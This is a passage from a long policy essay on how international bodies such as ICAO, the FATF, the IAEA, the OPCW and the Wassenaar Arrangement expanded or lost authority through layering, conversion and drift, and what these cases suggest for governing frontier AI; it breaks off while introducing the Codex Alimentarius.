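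A government whose regulator faced assessment by the United States had good reason to prefer an audit by an organization in which it had a vote. This is an inference from the timing and the incentives, but a later dispute followed a similar pattern. The European Union grew impatient with ICAO's slow progress on aircraft emissions and drew up its own trading scheme, which would have applied to foreign airlines. ICAO members then agreed on a global offsetting scheme as a compromise. In both cases, a large market showed it was willing to act alone, which made a common programme preferable for everyone else.

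### The treaty underneath, and the evidence on compliance

The audits needed no new treaty and checked an obligation that already existed. States had accepted the duty to oversee safety when they joined the Chicago Convention, and the 1992 resolution reaffirmed it. The Assembly could also adopt the programme by vote, so a reluctant state could not veto it. In the terms of Mahoney and Thelen's grid, the defenders of the old arrangement had little power to block the change.

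The newsletter Regroup Playbook, among others, has recently suggested exploring an "ICAO for AI", with common safety rules and incident reports that companies can file without fear of punishment. A forum without a treaty could copy ICAO's audit manual, but it would lack the treaty obligations that ICAO's audits rest on.

It is also hard to say how much the audits have improved safety. ICAO measures how effectively each state implements oversight, but in its published histories of the programme it mostly counts audits, not improvements. It does report that follow-up missions checked whether states had carried out their corrective plans, and it maintains that problems were resolved faster as results became more public. That is plausible, but ICAO is judging its own work. Accident rates have fallen to historic lows, but better aircraft and training would have reduced them anyway. Compliance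 remains uneven. In 2021, more than twenty years after the audits became compulsory, the FAA found that Mexico did not meet ICAO's standards.

### Outside enforcement

What happened to Mexico next shows that the pressure to comply comes from national regulators. The FAA moved the country to Category 2, which barred Mexican airlines from starting new services to the United States and US airlines from selling seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. ICAO has no power to impose such restrictions. The FAA did not need ICAO's audit because it had conducted its own, but it used ICAO's standards, which made the downgrade harder to dismiss as protectionism.

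This is outside enforcement, in which others penalize those who fall short of a forum's standards. It lets a weak organization have strong effects, because those imposing the penalty have power over the target. The European Union does something similar when it bans airlines with serious safety deficiencies from its airports.

The arrangement depends on outsiders having their own reasons to act, as the political scientist Julia Morse notes in another chapter of the Microsoft collection. The United States has such a reason because it does not want unsafe aircraft landing at its airports. The target must also want something that the outsider can withhold, and a country whose airlines never fly to America has little to fear from the FAA. Even a formal right to punish is of limited use if those who hold it are unwilling to act. In 1993, the IAEA referred North Korea to the UN Security Council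 for refusing an inspection. The Council has more legal power than any other international body, but for years it did little beyond calling on the country to comply.

Outside enforcement also tends to be slow and uncoordinated in an emergency. Each country's regulator decided for itself whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and ICAO's audits were never designed to produce a common decision.

### How a body without a treaty gained influence over 200 economies

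Outside enforcement matters most for a body without a treaty. The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in 1989, with a one-year mandate, to coordinate their efforts against money laundering, which at the time mainly meant laundering drug proceeds. In 1990, it published forty non-binding recommendations on the laws and controls that countries should adopt.

The attacks of September 2001 led to the largest addition to the FATF's mandate. *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) describes how the United States, through legislation and executive orders, and international bodies including the FATF combined measures against money laundering and terrorist financing into one regime. The FATF issued special recommendations on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks. In 2012, it added the financing of weapons of mass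 destruction to its main standards, and in 2018 it extended them to virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies.

The FATF could handle each new subject with procedures it already had. It did not need a new secretariat for terrorist financing, because its members could add questions to the reviews they were already carrying out. The lack of a treaty also helped. Morse argues that states are more willing to revise standards and submit to close monitoring when neither has the force of law. But the timing fits poorly with the idea that layering works without shocks, because it took a catastrophe to make governments want to use these procedures for terrorism.

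The main part of that machinery is peer review, which the FATF calls mutual evaluation. About once a decade, a team of experts assesses a country's laws, then visits to see how well its authorities apply them. The experts are officials from other governments, and they know their own countries will be evaluated too. The country can comment on a draft report before all the members discuss it and publish the final version.

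The group also extended its reach to non-members. It has 39 members, but most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies modelled on it and have committed to its standards. Altogether, its recommendations have spread to about 200 economies. The Security Council has written some of them into its own resolutions, which gives these informal standards some of the legal weight they originally lacked.

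### From peer pressure to public lists

At first, the FATF's members explicitly rejected blacklists and relied on peer pressure. In 2000, eleven years after the group's founding, they began to name "non-cooperative" countries and territories. Some of these had never joined the group or agreed to its rules. Under the current system, which dates from 2010, the FATF publishes two lists three times a year: a "black" list of the countries with the most serious failings and a "grey" list of those that have promised to fix theirs under closer monitoring.

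The lists are supposed to work through banks. A bank in London or New York may delay payments from a country listed for weak controls, charge customers there more, or stop dealing with the country. The listed country's banks then press their government to comply. Market pressure would thus enforce the rules from outside, without any government having to announce a sanction.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested the idea statistically. She found that listing a country led international banks to move resources away from it, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws making terrorist financing a crime. The second result matters most here because it means a non-binding list changed national legislation.

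The size of the financial effect is harder to establish, because countries on the list differ from others in many ways and money might have left them anyway. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to address this with two methods. One used machine learning to adjust for many other influences on capital flows. The other compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, on the assumption that little else would have changed at that moment. The first method put the fall in banking and capital inflows after grey-listing at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and the second at 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When a country came off the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss returned. Records of individual payments also show that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad.

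Other researchers, however, used a fuller record of listings and found no statistically significant link between being listed and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They argued that a warning about a whole country gives banks little useful information, because banks have to consult dozens of official lists, which often conflict, and can buy detailed information on individual clients from commercial screening firms.

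These results are difficult to reconcile fully because the studies use different data and methods. But governments may respond to the prospect of economic damage whether or not the threat is real. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and campaigners have used that prospect to press governments to comply, and how governments have used it to overcome opposition to new laws. For many years, the evidence of actual damage was largely anecdotal. If governments comply mainly because they believe listing will harm their economies, the lists are cheap to run but may be fragile, because a few countries that ignored them without obvious harm could weaken that belief for everyone.

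### Whether the pressure is fair, and whether it changes practice

Critics of the FATF say it applies its standards unevenly. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan, which are among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy, had never been listed for failing to meet the standards. Secrecy in places like these helps illicit money leave Africa, yet African states have repeatedly appeared on the list. Canada had also escaped listing, despite a series of studies revealing widespread money laundering in British Columbia. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) complain in *Do Things Fall Apart?* that people commonly assume the evaluations are infallible, and that few scholars have examined the politics and biases behind them.

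The formal evaluations are the same for everyone, and richer states' greater capacity to pass them may explain part of the pattern. That does not resolve the complaint about who sets the rules, because thirty-nine members decide them for some 200 economies, most of which have no direct vote. Outside enforcement makes the imbalance worse, since the threat of losing access to major banks is far more serious for a small economy than for the countries where those banks are based.

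It is also unclear what compliance means in practice. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that the early lists achieved nearly universal adoption of the FATF's standards. But adopting a standard mostly means passing a law, and Morse also measured compliance by whether states had such a law. Governments can pass one fairly quickly to get off a list and then do little to make banks apply the rules. The FATF's on-site visits are meant to catch this, but a team that comes once a decade can miss it.

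For AI, the equivalent would be a government that adopts an impressive testing law and never staffs the office that has to enforce it.

### Where layering breaks down

An added programme has only the access that others give it. ICAO audits governments and leaves airlines and airports to national regulators. FATF evaluators depend on national supervisors in the same way. Both systems work because these national authorities usually have the legal power to demand documents or enter premises. Where AI developers face no such regulator, a forum that reviewed its members' oversight of them would have little to review. A testing team alone would not solve this problem, because developers could still decide what to show it, as they can under the voluntary AI reporting and testing that governments have added so far.

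The funding that makes an addition possible can also distort it. ICAO's assessments and the WHO's reproduction programme both started with voluntary contributions, so they could begin before every member agreed to pay. ICAO then moved its audits to the regular budget. The UN's development work moved the other way, towards voluntary funding, and member states lost control over much of what they nominally govern. A donor that pays for AI evaluations could choose which risks the evaluators study. If the donor were a country with leading developers, it could quietly leave out the tests its companies were most likely to fail. Paying from regular dues reduces that danger, but it gives every member a say in the budget, including those that would prefer no testing.

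The states and companies that most need checking also have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary layer. Two thirds of ICAO's members did not take part in its first voluntary assessments. China and Russia have declined to join the opening phase of its emissions scheme, which is voluntary and runs through 2026. The nuclear Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, applies only in states that accept it.

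Aviation and finance overcame this in different ways. ICAO's Assembly could vote to make a voluntary programme compulsory, and it had a treaty duty to build on. The FATF had neither advantage, so its members reviewed one another and then published judgements about countries outside the group, which at the time needed access to the members' banks. To follow the FATF, an AI forum would need members that control something reluctant developers and governments could not easily do without, and that are willing to withhold it.

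## Conversion: putting existing powers to new uses

An organization can sometimes convert an existing power to a new use instead of adding a programme. In national politics this often happens through the courts. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which the US Congress passed in 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations used the Act to hinder labour by persuading federal judges that union organizing was also in restraint of trade.

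Conversion in an international body starts with an ambiguous rule. Some members or officials propose a new reading, often because the old one cannot deal with something that has happened. An assembly or governing board usually decides whether to adopt it, though the secretariat can settle routine matters itself. Officials then act on the new reading, and it becomes harder to challenge each time members go along. Mahoney and Thelen cite Adam Sheingate's work on the US Congress, where members reinterpreted the rules to set precedents that changed how much power the Speaker and minorities had. Opponents can object at any stage. If they lose, they can refuse to cooperate or, as a last resort, leave.

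People who propose a conversion tend to argue that they are applying the rule as written, because if they admitted to a new purpose, others could reply that members should amend the text.

### Implied powers and their limits

International law limits how far a new reading of a founding treaty can go, because the usual rules of treaty interpretation apply. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters read the words in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider subsequent practice in applying the treaty, if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means.

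An organization can also have implied powers, which its treaty does not mention but which it needs to do its job. In a 1949 case about whether the United Nations could claim compensation for harm to its staff, the International Court of Justice held that the UN had such powers. The court set a strict test, requiring that a power be "essential to the performance of its duties".

The principle of speciality limits conversion. Unlike states, which have general competence, an international organization has only the powers its members gave it, for the purposes they share. It can use those powers fully within its field but cannot choose a new field for itself.

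### The WHO's question about nuclear weapons

The WHO ran into this limit when it sought a legal opinion on nuclear weapons. In 1993, its Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Assembly argued that prevention was the only remedy, because no health service could cope with even one nuclear weapon, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The Court voted eleven to three that it could not give the opinion.

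A UN agency may ask the International Court of Justice only about legal questions that arise within the scope of the agency's activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court accepted that the WHO had asked a legal question, and that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and even take preventive measures. But the Court reasoned that those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was legal. The WHO could therefore do its work without knowing the answer, and the power to ask was not a necessary implication of its constitution.

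One very broad clause in the WHO's constitution allows it "to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", and that objective is the highest possible level of health for everyone. The judges still found no sufficient connection. Broad wording gives an agency more freedom in how it pursues its purpose, but it does not bring everything that affects that purpose within the agency's mandate.

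The judges also considered how the UN system divides its work, and held that questions about the use of force and disarmament belong to the United Nations itself, not to its specialized agencies. If an agency could rule on the legality of a weapon merely because the weapon affected its goals, there would be little point in having specialized agencies.

The WHO's supporters could not rely on past practice either, because the organization's earlier resolutions and reports had covered the health effects of nuclear war but not its legality. The 1993 resolution was the first to raise the legal question, and it passed over opposition, so the Court would not treat it as evidence that the members agreed. The vote also did not prove that the resolution was within the WHO's powers, since a resolution can follow every procedural rule and still exceed them.

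That last point poses only a limited threat to ambitious majorities. The Court repeated its earlier view that each organ must, at least in the first place, decide its own jurisdiction. It reviewed the WHO's decision because the WHO had asked it for an opinion and it had to check that the request was valid. Members who lose an ordinary vote usually cannot get a similar ruling, so the limits of a mandate depend heavily on politics.

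### What the opinion means for an agency that claims AI

An agency can make a good case for dealing with AI where AI affects the work it already does. Under their existing mandates, the WHO could study whether AI systems make it easier to create dangerous pathogens and help health services prepare, and ICAO could set standards for AI in cockpits.

It would be much harder for either body to claim power over AI development in general. The WHO might argue that it can decide which models a company may release, because frontier models might cause a pandemic and prevention is better than cure. This would closely resemble its argument about nuclear weapons. The WHO would have to show that it could not do its existing job without this power, which would be difficult because it prepares for outbreaks in much the same way whatever their cause.

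The nuclear precedent fits AI imperfectly, because the judges relied partly on disarmament already belonging to another part of the UN. That reasoning would apply directly to military AI, but less clearly to civilian models, for which no UN body has sole responsibility. An agency could also build up practice gradually, publishing technical work that members accept without objection before it claims anything more controversial. But the WHO's reports on the effects of nuclear weapons never became practice on their legality, and twenty years of reports on AI and health would not by themselves amount to practice in licensing models.

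### Nuclear inspection after Iraq

The IAEA was better placed to convert its powers, because nobody doubted that nuclear material fell within its remit. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every state without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, known as safeguards, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA sets out the details. In practice, inspectors concentrated on the material that governments declared. They checked the accounts for it and, on routine inspections, visited agreed points in the declared facilities.

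Iraq had such an agreement, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. They then found signs that North Korea might have undeclared plutonium. More encouragingly, South Africa had given up its weapons and joined the treaty, and its openness showed how much inspectors could learn from a cooperative government.

*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013), by an IAEA lawyer, describes how the agency's Board of Governors reinterpreted a rule in February 1992. The rule required states to provide the design of a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived, and states had been able to wait until about six months beforehand. The Board now read the same words to mean as soon as a government decided to build the facility or authorize its construction.

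The Board also affirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to check whether a state's declaration was complete, not just correct, so they could look for material that a government had left out. The Board said it was confirming existing law, and the text supports this, since a promise covering all nuclear material means little if inspectors can examine only what the government chooses to list. But the practice had been much narrower for about twenty years, so the decision was a conversion of the agreements.

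The Board had done something similar in 1974. Older agreements prohibited states from using certain items for "any military purposes", which seemed to allow nuclear explosives for civil engineering. The Director General proposed reading the phrase to exclude every nuclear explosive, because nobody could technically tell a peaceful one from a weapon. The Board accepted this reading, although a few states had reservations. Agreements of that type concluded since 1975 have explicitly prohibited every nuclear explosive.

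A state can still resist a new reading after most others have accepted it. In 2003 Iran agreed to the new, earlier deadline for providing design information, but in 2007 it announced that it would return to the old one. The IAEA replied that Iran could not make that change on its own.

### Sorting measures by legal authority

The 1992 decisions established what inspectors were entitled to look for, but not how they would find it. In 1993, the Board asked for proposals, and the secretariat began a review called Programme 93+2, which was meant to take two years. In 1995, the secretariat divided its proposals into Part 1, measures it believed existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2, measures it thought required new legal authority. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) reports on early progress with both parts, and the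 agency's *Strengthening measures* lists what the new authority later added.

| | Possible under existing agreements | Needed new consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Earlier design information, satellite images, questions about closed facilities | Reports on the whole fuel cycle from mines to waste, on research without nuclear material, and on making and exporting sensitive equipment |
| **Environmental sampling** | At places inspectors could already enter | At other locations |
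| **Access** | Routine inspections without notice | Any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and other locations in the fuel cycle |
| **Practical arrangements** | Cameras and electronic seals that send data to Vienna | Simpler approval of inspectors and multiple-entry visas |

Environmental sampling is the most instructive case because only some of it required new consent. Inspectors wipe surfaces and test the samples for tiny traces of nuclear material, which can reveal work that an operator has not declared. They could start using this method at once where they already had a right of entry, but they needed fresh consent to use it elsewhere. A new reading of existing powers can thus let an organization make better use of the access it has, but it does not usually provide access that the members have not granted.

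The measures possible under existing agreements are an example of conversion. In June 1995, the Board "took note" of the plan to go ahead with them and urged states to cooperate, but it did not formally adopt the secretariat's legal analysis. Rockwood treats the Board's response as agreement with that analysis. Not having to endorse the legal theory may have made it easier for doubtful governments to let the measures pass.

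The rest was layering. A committee negotiated a new agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997. Sixty-one states attended the committee's first round of meetings. A state that accepts the protocol keeps its safeguards agreement and takes on further duties, and the protocol prevails if the two conflict. According to an IAEA leaflet, inspectors can use the protocol to demand access to any building on a nuclear site within 24 hours, or in some cases within two hours.

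### How far each route got

Conversion was faster and reached every state with a comprehensive agreement, at least on paper. By the summer of 1996, the IAEA was preparing to take samples at more facilities in ten states, had tested unannounced inspections at a fuel plant, and was receiving images by satellite from a storage vault in Switzerland. About 100 inspectors were due to finish training in sampling by September.

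Cooperation was weaker. The secretariat sent a questionnaire on national accounting systems to 59 states and two regional bodies, with replies due by the end of February 1996. By the end of July, it had received 25 replies. Reinterpreting an organization's existing powers can establish its right to request information, but some governments will still be slow to provide it.

The Additional Protocol spread more slowly. After more than 27 years, at the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73 percent) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the comprehensive agreement in force, and four had neither. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows how much the pace varied.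 Australia signed in September 1997 and brought its protocol into force that December. The Board approved Algeria's in 2004, but Algeria did not sign until 2018 and had still not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

Some governments, including Brazil's, want to keep the protocol voluntary. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insists on a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary measures, according to Hiroshima for Peace. These governments argue that states which have already renounced nuclear weapons should not have to keep accepting new burdens. This limits what the IAEA can achieve by reinterpreting the older agreements, because reading the protocol's duties into them would undo the compromise that made the protocol acceptable.

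The secretariat's best decision was probably to separate the measures by legal authority. If it had put everything into one package, sampling at declared sites might have had to wait for agreement on research laboratories and mines. If it had claimed that existing agreements covered everything, objections to the more doubtful claims could have discredited the sound ones. Because safeguards were one of the agency's statutory functions, the secretariat also wanted the regular budget to cover most of the cost, with voluntary contributions covering the rest. It estimated the total at $5.3 million for 1997 and $6.5 million for 1998.

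### How the chemical weapons inspectorate gained the power to assign blame

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, carried out a more contentious conversion in 2018. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015, the Security Council set up a joint OPCW-United Nations investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others.

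The joint investigation's mandate lapsed in late 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed several Security Council attempts to restart independent investigations. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, called the lack of attribution a "major gap". In March 2018, a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury gave the United Kingdom a strong reason of its own to act.

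Britain took the matter to a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the Convention's members, where no state can veto ordinary decisions. Thirty other countries supported its draft. Opponents proposed five amendments and lost on all of them, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The draft passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

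Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) notes that the decision to give the OPCW this disputed power needed a two-thirds majority. Only votes for and against count towards that majority, so the proposal won with 77 percent. If abstentions had counted, its share would have been 62 percent and it would have failed. The voting rule therefore let members give the OPCW the power even though fewer than two thirds of those at the session voted for it.

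### The case for and against the decision

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) relies on several existing provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which mentions identifying attackers. The Conference may decide any matter within the Convention's scope. It must oversee implementation, promote the Convention's object and purpose, and review compliance. The secretariat must carry out the Convention's verification measures and report any doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve.

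The members made the new power compulsory only for Syria. There, the secretariat was to identify the perpetrators in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission found that chemical weapons had been, or had probably been, used and the joint investigation had not already issued a report. Elsewhere, the Director-General could offer experts to help identify attackers only if the state investigating an attack on its own territory asked for them.

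Two days later, the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the decision as unlawful in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018). It argued that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute responsibility, and that members could create such a mandate only by amending the Convention. It also argued that attribution was part of the power to coerce states, which belonged to the Security Council alone.

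The argument about the Security Council is fairly weak. A finding that a government used sarin does not compel that government to do anything, and the Convention already requires the Conference to review compliance, which is difficult if nobody may say who violated the ban. The argument about amendment is more serious. The Convention requires the secretariat to carry out the verification measures it provides for, and a new kind of investigation is not obviously one of them. The WHO case showed that a valid vote cannot give a body a power it lacks. Supporters also cannot rely on subsequent practice while a substantial minority objects, because practice counts only if it shows that the parties agree.

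The OPCW still has a better case than the WHO had, because chemical weapons are its whole purpose and the dispute is about how it may work within that field. Russia proposed amending the Convention, but a single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia could have blocked attribution there, just as it could in the Security Council.

### Findings and the disputes that followed

Opposition continued after the vote. Members normally adopted budgets by consensus, but in November 2018 they had to vote on one that included money for attribution. Shortly afterwards, the Convention's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) attributes the failure to disagreements over Syria, the joint investigation and attribution. The conversion therefore made it harder for the OPCW to agree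 on its wider work.

In its first findings, issued in 2020, the new Investigation and Identification Team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council then condemned the attacks, again by vote. HSToday reports that the Council also expressed concern that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. In later reports, the team attributed attacks on Saraqib and Douma to the Syrian air force, and one on Marea to Islamic State.

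The Syrian government refused to cooperate, so the team worked without access to the sites. In April 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, a modest penalty for a government that the organization's investigators had found responsible for gassing its own population. The conversion allowed the OPCW to reach and publish independent findings, but stronger consequences still depended on the Security Council or individual governments.

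### Which AI forums have powers to convert?

For a conversion to succeed, an organization needs a text broad enough to cover the new use, and the use must fall within a field its members have already assigned to it. It also needs a voting rule that stops any single opponent from blocking a decision. The IAEA's Board can settle most questions by simple majority, and the OPCW's Conference by two thirds. Finally, it needs an existing power that is useful for the new purpose. Both organizations had inspectors, laboratories and members with a legal duty to cooperate before anyone proposed a new reading of their texts.

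Most AI forums lack that last condition. No treaty requires anyone to cooperate with the network of AI institutes. The AI summits have changed their emphasis from one host to the next, but they have had no powers over developers to redirect. Microsoft noted in 2024 that the OECD had begun work on monitoring how organizations apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, but this work was limited to organizations that choose to adopt the code. Companies might drop out of a voluntary code if it were interpreted more strictly.

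The OECD has a more useful power under its founding convention, in which members agree to provide the information it needs for its tasks. It could, in principle, ask governments what they know about the risks of frontier models. But the OECD normally acts by agreement of all its members, so one government could block the request. Governments can also pass on only what developers have told them. The UN Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind all states, but any of five governments can veto them.

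The best prospects may be in bodies that few people think of as AI forums. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits states from helping anyone make chemical weapons. It also requires them to apply the ban to people and companies on their territory, and to inform the OPCW of the laws and other measures they use to do so. The OPCW's Conference could decide, by a two-thirds majority, that these reports should explain how each government prevents AI models from helping users make a nerve agent. This would be a fairly natural reading of an existing duty and would apply to nearly every country. But it would cover only one of the risks from frontier AI and would give the OPCW no right to test a model.

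## Drift: how unchanged mandates lose force, and when they gain it

Layering and conversion both need somebody to propose a change and carry it through. Drift happens when nobody updates a rule as circumstances change, so that after some years the rule has a different effect.

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, gives an American example that shows each of these steps. In 1974, Congress passed a law on workplace benefits, mainly pensions. A minor clause barred states from regulating health plans that employers financed themselves. Hardly anyone noticed, because most plans at the time came from insurers, who pooled the risks of many firms. Companies then realized they could avoid state regulation by financing their own plans, and rushed to do so. As the number of uninsured Americans rose, the clause increasingly hindered states that wanted to extend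 coverage. Employers only had to stop Congress from revising it, which they did fairly easily.

### Why blocking an update can be enough

People who want to weaken a rule often cannot repeal it, because it is popular or because they lack the votes. If the rule is losing force anyway, they can oppose every attempt to repair it. Hacker and colleagues use the US federal minimum wage as an example. The law does not link it to inflation, so its value falls as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Employers who want lower wage costs can therefore get them without Congress voting for a cut.

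Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, add that blocking is usually less visible than repeal and harder to trace to a particular group. It does not have to be deliberate, since lawmakers may agree that a rule is out of date but still give priority to something else. Blocking is easiest in a forum that works by consensus.

Hacker and colleagues say the likelihood of drift depends on three things: how sensitive a rule's effects are to its surroundings, whether its designers made it easy to update, and how easily opponents can block an update. They do not list discretion, though Mahoney and Thelen's grid pairs drift with wide discretion. Hacker's own grid, published six years before theirs, puts drift where officials have little room to reinterpret a rule and lawmakers cannot easily replace it. The two grids seem to describe different kinds of neglect. Officials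 with wide discretion can let a vague rule lapse, while a precise rule can go out of date even if officials enforce it faithfully. Hacker's grid is the better guide to rules that contain a number or a list, as most proposed rules for frontier AI do.

### Refugees whom the 1951 definition does not cover

The 1951 Refugee Convention is an example of drift in international law. Savage Minds' *Solemn Anniversaries* (2026) summarizes the Convention's definition of a refugee as someone outside their country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. At first, the definition covered only people who were refugees because of events before 1951.

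Governments soon dealt with that limit. When Soviet forces invaded Hungary in 1956, western European states reasoned that the crisis stemmed from the Soviet takeover of the 1940s, so Hungarians who fled could still qualify as refugees. Swissinfo's *UN Refugee Convention turns 75 amid rising political pressures* (2026) describes this reasoning and reports that states lifted the restrictions on time and place in 1967. The 1956 reinterpretation was a conversion and the 1967 change was a formal update, but both kept the requirement of persecution.

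The Oxford scholar Alexander Betts argues in *State fragility, refugee status and ‘survival migration’*, published in Forced Migration Review, that people's reasons for fleeing now fit that requirement less often. Fewer flee governments that persecute them, and more flee governments too weak to keep them safe or fed. Between 2000 and 2010, an estimated two million Zimbabweans entered South Africa alone as their country collapsed. Only a tiny minority had faced individual persecution, so the rest fell outside the definition, and governments in the region deported hundreds of thousands.

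The same text produced very different results elsewhere. Kenya treated all Somalis as refugees, even during much of the famine and drought of 2011, while Angola rounded up and deported hundreds of thousands of Congolese. *Clarifying survival migration* (Betts, 2014) compares six such cases and attributes the differences mainly to the incentives of the officials and politicians in charge. When these decision-makers stood to benefit, at home or abroad, from protecting people, they extended the rule to cover the newcomers. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, seemed to have little independent influence on these decisions, although Betts accepts that it has had more in other countries.

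Some dispute that the Convention has drifted. In *Refugee Convention remains 'lifeline' 75 years after adoption, says UN*, Donmez (2026) reports that UNHCR's Elizabeth Tan rejected the argument that the treaty no longer suits today's world. In her view, it still provides a way to distinguish refugees from other migrants. If that was always its purpose, it was never meant to cover people fleeing hunger, and its reach has not shrunk. Betts replies in effect that the drafters expected the definition to evolve, through court rulings or further agreements. African states adopted a broader definition in 1969, but governments have applied it unevenly.

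Anyone who claims that a rule has drifted has to say what the rule was for, and people who benefit from the drift have an incentive to describe that purpose narrowly. An AI forum could reduce this problem by recording, alongside each technical limit, the risk it is meant to address.

### When rich members stop paying

A mandate can also lose force when the main funders reject a policy adopted by a majority and direct their money elsewhere. Hanrieder calls this organizational drift.

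At UNESCO in the 1970s, a coalition of developing countries pushed for a New World Information and Communication Order to make the flow of news less dependent on Western media. Hanrieder describes how the United States and the United Kingdom withheld contributions and then left UNESCO for a time. The WHO had a milder version of the same dispute. After its Assembly endorsed a Model List of Essential Medicines in the late 1970s, the United States withheld contributions and forced the WHO to accept zero real growth in its regular budget. Donors increasingly took their health projects to the World Bank and, around 2000, to new public-private partnerships.

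The WHO kept its constitution and voting rules while other bodies took over more of the work. Its list of essential medicines, which was disputed when it was adopted, has fared better than the organization. The WHO still maintains the list, and many countries base their own lists on it. A cheap standard that governments find useful can apparently outlast a dispute over its adoption.

If a majority in a UN body adopted strict AI rules, the countries with frontier developers could move to a smaller group in the same way. A forum can also lose influence without such a dispute, as the Global Partnership on AI arguably did before the OECD absorbed its work in 2024.

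### The export-control group that could not update its list

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It replaced a Cold War body in 1996. Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* notes that the arrangement has no treaty and takes all decisions by consensus. It has 42 members, including Russia.

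A list of sensitive technologies needs regular revision because it cannot cover something nobody had built when members last agreed on it. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the European Union's latest update includes decisions that the Wassenaar Arrangement took in 2025, so the group can still agree on some items. The law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) is therefore probably too sweeping when it says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The blockage seems worst for emerging technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chips.

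The other members cannot easily remove Russia, because it would not vote for its own expulsion. An analysis quoted in WorldECR (2024) suggests that Russia values membership partly for the status and partly for the veto. That makes Russia close to a parasitic symbiont in Mahoney and Thelen's sense.

Galvin and Hacker expect those who lose from drift to look for another venue, and to settle for a second-best solution because the old rule is still in place. Several Wassenaar members did so. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* lists eleven countries that had introduced or announced such controls, including Japan, Australia and nine in Europe.

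The European Union first had to get round its own rule that its common list may contain only items that member states have committed themselves internationally to control. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that in May 2025 the member states confirmed commitments that Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted, which allowed the European Commission to add a separate series of EU-only entries. These covered chips with a processing performance score of at least 6,000. In April 2026, the member states accepted further commitments, which extended the controls to data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. Once they no longer needed Russia's consent, the member states took less than a year to agree to tighten a technical limit.

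The workaround is a layer that grew in response to drift. It covers fewer countries than a Wassenaar decision would, and exporters have to follow several lists that may not match. Its effect also depends on which countries take part. Those that acted include the main makers of chipmaking equipment, so their controls matter even if others refuse to join. A similar group of AI regulators without the United States or China would have much less to withhold.

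### How food standards gained legal weight

Changing circumstances can also strengthen a rule that nobody has amended. Galvin and Hacker's cases include two American programmes, welfare and disability insurance, that expanded through drift. The best international example concerns food.

Two UN agencies, the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization, set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the early 1960s to write food standards, such as limits on pesticide residue in fruit. Governments could ignore these standards without legal consequences.

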